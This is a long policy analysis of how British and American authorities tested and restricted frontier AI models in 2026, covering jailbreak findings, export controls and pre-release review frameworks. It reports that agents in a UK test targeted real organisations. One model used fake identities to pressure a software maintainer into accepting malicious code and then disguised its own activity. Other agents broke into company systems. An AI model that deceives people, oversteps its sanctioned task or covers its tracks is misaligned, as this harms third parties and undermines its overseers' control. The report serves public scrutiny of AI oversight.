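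The think tank proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how long a task it can sustain, how dangerous the results are and how many people could reproduce it. On that scale, UK AISI's finding looks moderate. The jailbreak worked on more than one kind of hacking question and on some short sequences of actions, but a specialist government team had to make it, and long attacks still failed. The finding is a reason to keep testing and repairing the safeguards. Whether it also justified delaying the launch depends on how much harm a few more weeks of testing could have prevented, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

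The minister also told peers that the institute publishes its findings so that others can act on them. The institute published separate posts on the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but by late November its blog had none on Fable 5's safeguards. The public knows what the institute found about those safeguards because Anthropic published the findings.

### Which "tangible changes" can anyone document?

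Narayan told Parliament in April that UK AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment. The best public support for that claim was already several months old. In September 2025, Anthropic described its work with government testers, as Ticong (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company said it gave them models at several stages of development, versions that the public never saw, and internal security information. The testers tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic used what they found to change its defences. UK AISI published its own post on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI the same month.

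So there is evidence for the minister's claim, at least for one developer's safeguards, but much less for the 2026 models. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and gives advice to organisations, but doesn't mention any changes by Anthropic. Anthropic promised to keep improving Fable 5's safeguards and working with the institute. Its account of the institute's tests doesn't identify a fix made before launch, and with testing still in progress there was little time for one. Developers may well have made changes that nobody announced, but Narayan's answer doesn't help to find them. Even its count of "over 30 models" is the same as in Narayan's answer of October 2025.

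Changes before release also depend on the developer giving the institute early access. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, and that this had caused concern in the government. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Neither side had explained the difference.

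### When the tests went wrong

That refusal came weeks after UK AISI disclosed a failure in its own testing. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had begun targeting real people and organisations. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

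AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

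Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Those rates don't reliably predict what the models would do elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The institute had also given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved.

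The government response on record comes almost entirely from the institute. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and helped it clean up what the agents had left behind. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring of tests and better checks that tasks are solvable, and planned an independent review by METR. In late September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It followed up on the incident with an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. It repeated the NCSC's standard advice for everyone else. The incident report doesn't mention any decision by ministers.

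Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and model behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. It later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This might be the kind of change Narayan had in mind, but Ticong doesn't report that the institute's finding caused it. Anthropic also cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour.

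### No power to stop a release

The government maintained throughout that most AI should be regulated where people use it. In February 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed". MPs began to argue that the evidence already showed this. In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's testing hadn't stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her example is a stronger argument for new powers than a criticism of the testing, since the institute couldn't have blocked Grok whatever it found. Narayan answered that the law already covered many of the images and that conversations on further policy were continuing. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked where the government's promised AI bill was. In the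 exchange published by Westminster Brief, Narayan instead described progress on the government's plan for AI and growth.

In July, a minister told the Lords that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" and described it as a way to seize AI's opportunities, according to Westminster Brief. Pressure for stricter regulation continued, and speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for UK AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

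Ministers have two main arguments against giving the institute such powers: sector regulators know their own industries, and developers give the institute early access because they respect it. The first is true, but it addresses only part of the problem, because Ofcom can tell a network operator to strengthen its defences but can't repair a model's safeguards. The second has looked weaker since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A British power to block launches would also have limits, because a developer could release the model abroad, where attackers could use it against British targets.

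On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a much stronger warning. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control. The same day, he had UK AISI's advice published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

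Burnham's measures were mostly diplomatic and administrative. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would commit countries to four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, both of which remain voluntary.

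The announcement included only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament when UK AISI tested Mythos Preview. It would toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The National Cyber Action Plan, which Kendall and Jarvis had promised "shortly" in April, was due on 9 December. Burnham's office didn't mention an AI bill or a power for UK AISI to delay a release.

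## Why did the United States force two models offline?

Britain responded to UK AISI's findings about Anthropic's models with advice and letters. The US Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026, barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, three days after their launch. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

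The department's order cited a danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. Officials who spoke to reporters put more weight on a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found and on Anthropic's failure to take it seriously. The government doesn't appear to have published an evaluation that supports either reason.

### From launch to shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the dispute to the weeks before the launch. Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 trusted partners for Mythos with the government, then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House then threatened export controls, although a source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecom firm without any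 such threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated.

Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the 9 June launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected.

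That week, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of Anthropic's rivals, according to Herrera and Nolan. Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and at least five other companies had contacted the administration by Friday morning. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have meant to harm the company. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

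The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, and so about whether the order was a last resort. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company got a phone call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

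The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and it gave no specific details of the security concern. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

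Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m. The threat of criminal penalties is enough to explain that decision, though *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

### What did the Amazon report show?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. This first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June in its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

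Security teams call such code a proof of concept. They use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but an attacker can use it as a starting point. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concerns centred on this ability, citing people familiar with them.

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing special. The company reported that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. When it tried eight models on the exploit, all of them reproduced it, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

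Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She said the researchers had asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and that after it refused at first, they got their result through a manual process with several steps. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes her view that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved, also said the findings didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

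Anthropic conceded slightly more than Moussouris did. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous requests close to the line don't slip through. Anthropic said the Amazon technique had got into this safety margin but had not reached the harmful behaviour that the margin guards against. So the safeguards did fail to block something they were supposed to, even if it was minor.

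Officials thought the jailbreak was serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

That last remark helps to explain why Anthropic's comparison failed to persuade the government. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by the power of the model behind the safeguards. If a technique gets Fable 5 to do one thing that it should refuse, the obvious worry is what else the technique might get it to do. Showing that a weaker model can match the one result doesn't settle this. A better test would be whether the technique works on tasks that only a model of Mythos's class can do.

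Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such capabilities, but its post doesn't describe a test of that kind. The post also omits the prompts, the number of attempts and the success rates for its comparison with other models. Anthropic is probably right that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, since people outside Anthropic who knew the details agreed. It is still unclear whether the technique could have led to anything worse.

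### Export law and remote access

The letter rested on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
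- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The bureau must see an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The department has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters take effect immediately, and the government doesn't publish them. Using one to control who could talk to an AI model was new.

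When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the question and the answer cross the border, but the model stays on its servers and the user never receives its weights or source code. U.S. export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The legal question is therefore whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

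The bureau's past positions suggest that export controls don't cover remote use of a model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau's 2016 rule doesn't count potential access to technology as a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Congress also seems to have thought that existing law didn't cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it, and the bill was still pending when the department wrote to Anthropic.

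The department has two plausible replies. One is that access can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a good legal argument, but distillation may be the more practical threat. Anthropic took it seriously enough to build classifiers against it into Fable 5.

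The other reply is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. This reading also fits the officials' worry about exploits better than the distillation theory does. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers, and it didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use.

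The order's breadth is another difficulty. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including a British hospital's security team and Anthropic's own engineers. The department could argue that a ban limited to a few countries wouldn't work because a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion some factual basis, but still calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

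Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who commented after its publication were more sceptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and might raise a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend, but it would not have restricted ordinary users. It would mainly have locked out Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the safeguards.

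On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the Act's process of interagency review and public notice before it identified the models as emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Members of Congress, 2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it.

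At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that the order had not gone through interagency review and that is-informed letters don't require it (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but his answer doesn't explain whether the separate process for emerging technologies applied.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models were "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects from government controls. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane.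 The court never ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington within two days of the shutdown, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the later negotiations, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

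The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and gave Anthropic's foreign employees the same permission. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

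This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the models, even though Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards. Officials could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public, so for Fable 5 they had to rely on the safeguards. The same concern would explain why the original order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict a model that runs without them, but the earlier dispute over the Korean company might be.

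On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said on X that the decision followed the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In another post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an awkward word because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed four weeks earlier, disclaims mandatory licensing of AI models.

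Anthropic has described only one technical change, a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The gain in safety looks modest whichever side was right about the jailbreak. Blocking the technique mostly inconveniences programmers if it gave attackers nothing new, and leaves other techniques to be found if it was a sign of a deeper weakness.

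Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*: the company will look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described its side in more detail:

- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
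- The company will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers, and it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

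Anthropic's list doesn't specify how long testers will have, or whether the company will wait for their results before a launch. The letter doesn't define what would count as breaking the commitments. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep them or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had acted for Legion, so it isn't neutral, but the clause it quotes is as open-ended as it says.

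### Did a government test lead to the order?

UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic said it had worked with the US government on this too. The jailbreak that UK AISI found is not reported to have prompted any US restriction. The order came less than a day after Amazon shared its report.

Kessler denied that Jassy had prompted the decision. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, according to S&P Global. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that such assessments are the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

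His account is possible, but the timing makes it hard to accept in full. CAISI could have assessed the model's capabilities before launch, and officials could have combined that work with Amazon's report on Friday. It is much less likely that anyone had time to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on harder tasks and compare the results with those from other models. In late June, CNAS was urging the government to set up a standing process for this kind of testing. If CAISI's earlier findings were enough to justify the order by themselves, Kessler would also have to explain why the government allowed the launch.

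CAISI's role in lifting the order is a little clearer. Anthropic reported that, by 30 June, the centre's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published this finding, so the claim rests on Anthropic's announcement alone. Spencer Fane's article repeats the verdict but takes it from that announcement.

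The sentence praises both the old and the new safeguards, even though Amazon's researchers got past the old ones. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why its parent department shut the model down over them. CAISI may have tested them only after the order, Lutnick may have acted on other advice, or Anthropic's summary may be more favourable than CAISI's actual judgement. A dated report from CAISI would show which explanation is right.

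Much of the other evidence reached the public through companies, leaks and people who had seen private documents:

| Evidence | How the public learned of it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Descriptions by Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed sources | A government assessment of how serious it was |
| Letter of 12 June | Reuters saw a copy, and Bloomberg published it | The risk evaluation behind it |
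| Letter of 26 June | Reporters saw copies | What Anthropic did to satisfy the government |
| Letter of 30 June | Lutnick quoted part of it on X, and Reuters saw a copy | The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments |
| Tests of weaker models | Anthropic's post | Prompts, number of attempts and success rates |
| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | One sentence in Anthropic's post | Dates, methods and results |

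Officials have been more open about what they expect from other developers. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the executive order.

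## How does the American pre-release review work?

The voluntary process that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Section 3 invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The process covers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that was good at biology but poor at hacking.

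### What the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defines a model that reaches the benchmark's threshold as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has a say in designing the process but isn't among those consulted on whether a model qualifies.

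Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order treats covered models as tools for defence as well as a danger, since Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use them where appropriate.

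Section 3 rules out any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The order's closing provisions leave each department's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 without breaching the order. They also create no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order to challenge a designation.

### One model's path through the review

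Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, and to the public on 1 April. The developer first has to decide whether to approach the government. It may not know how close its model is to the threshold, because the benchmark is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director can designate a model that its developer never submitted.

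If the developer comes forward, officials run the benchmark. The order doesn't specify whether they test the model with its safeguards on or off, how many attempts it gets, or what happens when the result is inconclusive, as 3 successes in 10 attempts can be. The classified documents may cover these points, but the public can't check whether they do.

If the director designates the model, the government can have access from 30 January, 30 days before the banks and power companies do. Some press accounts instead count the 30 days back from the public launch, which would start government access on 2 March, when the partners already had the model. Under the order's timing, officials can raise concerns before any partner gets access. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms.

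The government and the developer then agree on which partners get the model before the public. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for resolving disagreements. This is a serious gap, because the government and Anthropic had just had a dispute over a South Korean company on Anthropic's list. The order also doesn't specify how long the partners' exclusive access lasts, so the public launch on 1 April remains the developer's decision.

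Suppose the tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards fail within hours. The order attaches no consequence to these results. Reaching the threshold makes a model eligible for early access and a joint choice of partners, but the order sets no second threshold at which anyone must delay the release. Officials don't have to give the developer their reasons, decide by a certain date, inform Congress or publish anything. They could suggest repairs, ask for more time or use a separate legal power such as export controls. If they did none of these, the developer could release the model on 1 March.

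The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 9 July briefing for members of Congress, lists several other gaps in the order. The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold, which officials had not yet set. It provides no new money, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it was supposed to set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It is also unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. The briefing also notes a security risk, since federal systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would be an attractive target.

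Staffing may be the most pressing of these gaps. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired none of the experts it needed. PYMNTS quotes him as calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

### The request to OpenAI

Khan was reacting to the government's handling of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to open to everyone on 26 June. Two days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, at the government's request, according to The Information. The request came from two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model's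 launch.

About 20 companies took part in the preview. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". Altman had firsthand knowledge of the arrangement, so "approved" is probably the more accurate word.

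OpenAI complied but objected publicly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, including those who defend networks. The administration gave OpenAI "the green light" on 8 July, Axios reported, and the public launch followed the next day, 13 days later than planned.

None of this followed the order's plan. The framework didn't exist yet, and the government was supposed to get the model before the partners did. The reports mention security concerns and a wish to test new models, but no specific finding about GPT-5.6. Officials seem to have restricted the model to allow time for testing, rather than because of a poor test result.

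According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. It was voluntary in the sense that no reported legal order compelled it. But OpenAI knew what had happened to its main rival two weeks earlier, and Fable 5 was still offline. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. A company could accept that reasoning even if it thought the request was wrong, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate.

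### What is known about the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff presented the framework to companies the next day. These included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

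The administration didn't plan to publish the document and hadn't done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still couldn't tell about it. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. They weren't allowed to scan or photograph the text, so some are working from memory.

The fullest accounts are Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). They largely agree, though Nolan draws partly on Axios. The table compares both accounts with the order.

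| Question | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those that reach a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who decides or reviews? | The NSA director decides which models it covers | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Which version do officials get? | No rule | One as close to release as possible |
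| How do they protect it? | "Appropriate" security and confidentiality | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developer and government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| What follows a worrying result? | No rule | No reported rule |

The order and the framework define a covered model differently. The order relies on a measured level of cyber capability, while the framework reportedly uses "state-of-the-art" and "national security risks" without clearly defining either. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, a source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". Officials may still privately use the NSA's benchmark to decide which models are covered, but companies didn't seem to know.

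Asking for a nearly finished model avoids the weakness of UK AISI's tests on proxy models, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

Nolan reads the limits on employees' access as requiring a developer's own staff to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. This would be a significant restriction, since companies often use new models internally long before releasing them. But the order calls for protection against "insider-risk" when the government has access, so the limits may apply only to people handling the government's copy. It is unclear from the published accounts which reading is right.

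The biggest exclusion is open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts such models once they are released. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer can't take back an open model, which makes a test before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

The White House told American companies that it wouldn't test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The framework is voluntary, so it was never likely to cover those models. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." CAISI can still test the models after release, because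 its 2025 mandate includes assessing foreign systems. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved.

Five weeks after the White House finished the process, companies still didn't know how they were supposed to approach the government or who would review their models, according to sources in Axios' September report. By then, OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the highest cyber risk level in the company's policy. That makes Astra an obvious candidate for designation, but the Axios report doesn't mention a government review of it, and the order doesn't require anyone to announce one. A White House official said only that work with industry on implementation was continuing.

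### The September pact and the task force

According to the same Axios report, the summer's events showed that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by their unreleased models. In one such incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of an unreleased model. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models.

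On 29 September, Trump met technology executives and published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). They also promised "robust internal controls".

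The June order's benchmark measures what people could do with a model, while the pact responds to what models had done without being asked. The pact leaves the checking to the companies and auditors. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The reported terms don't require a developer to give the auditors' findings to the government or to delay a release because of them.

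Trump said that day that he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will help lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

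Trump didn't specify the task force's powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. Bessent's presence links the task force to the pre-release review, because the Treasury helped design the framework. The announcement, as reported, doesn't give the task force the power to stop a launch or to designate models, which is the NSA director's job.

### Voluntary in name only, or too weak?

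Critics with very different politics argue that the scheme amounts to a licence. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restrictions on Anthropic, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had called the order a de facto preapproval regime when Trump signed it says the events of June confirmed that view. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan much the same.

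The warnings that officials gave other developers in June and July support them. So does the shutdown of Fable 5, which David Sacks says followed a refusal to cooperate. Anthropic's side disputes his account, but other developers could still conclude that refusing to cooperate risks a shutdown.

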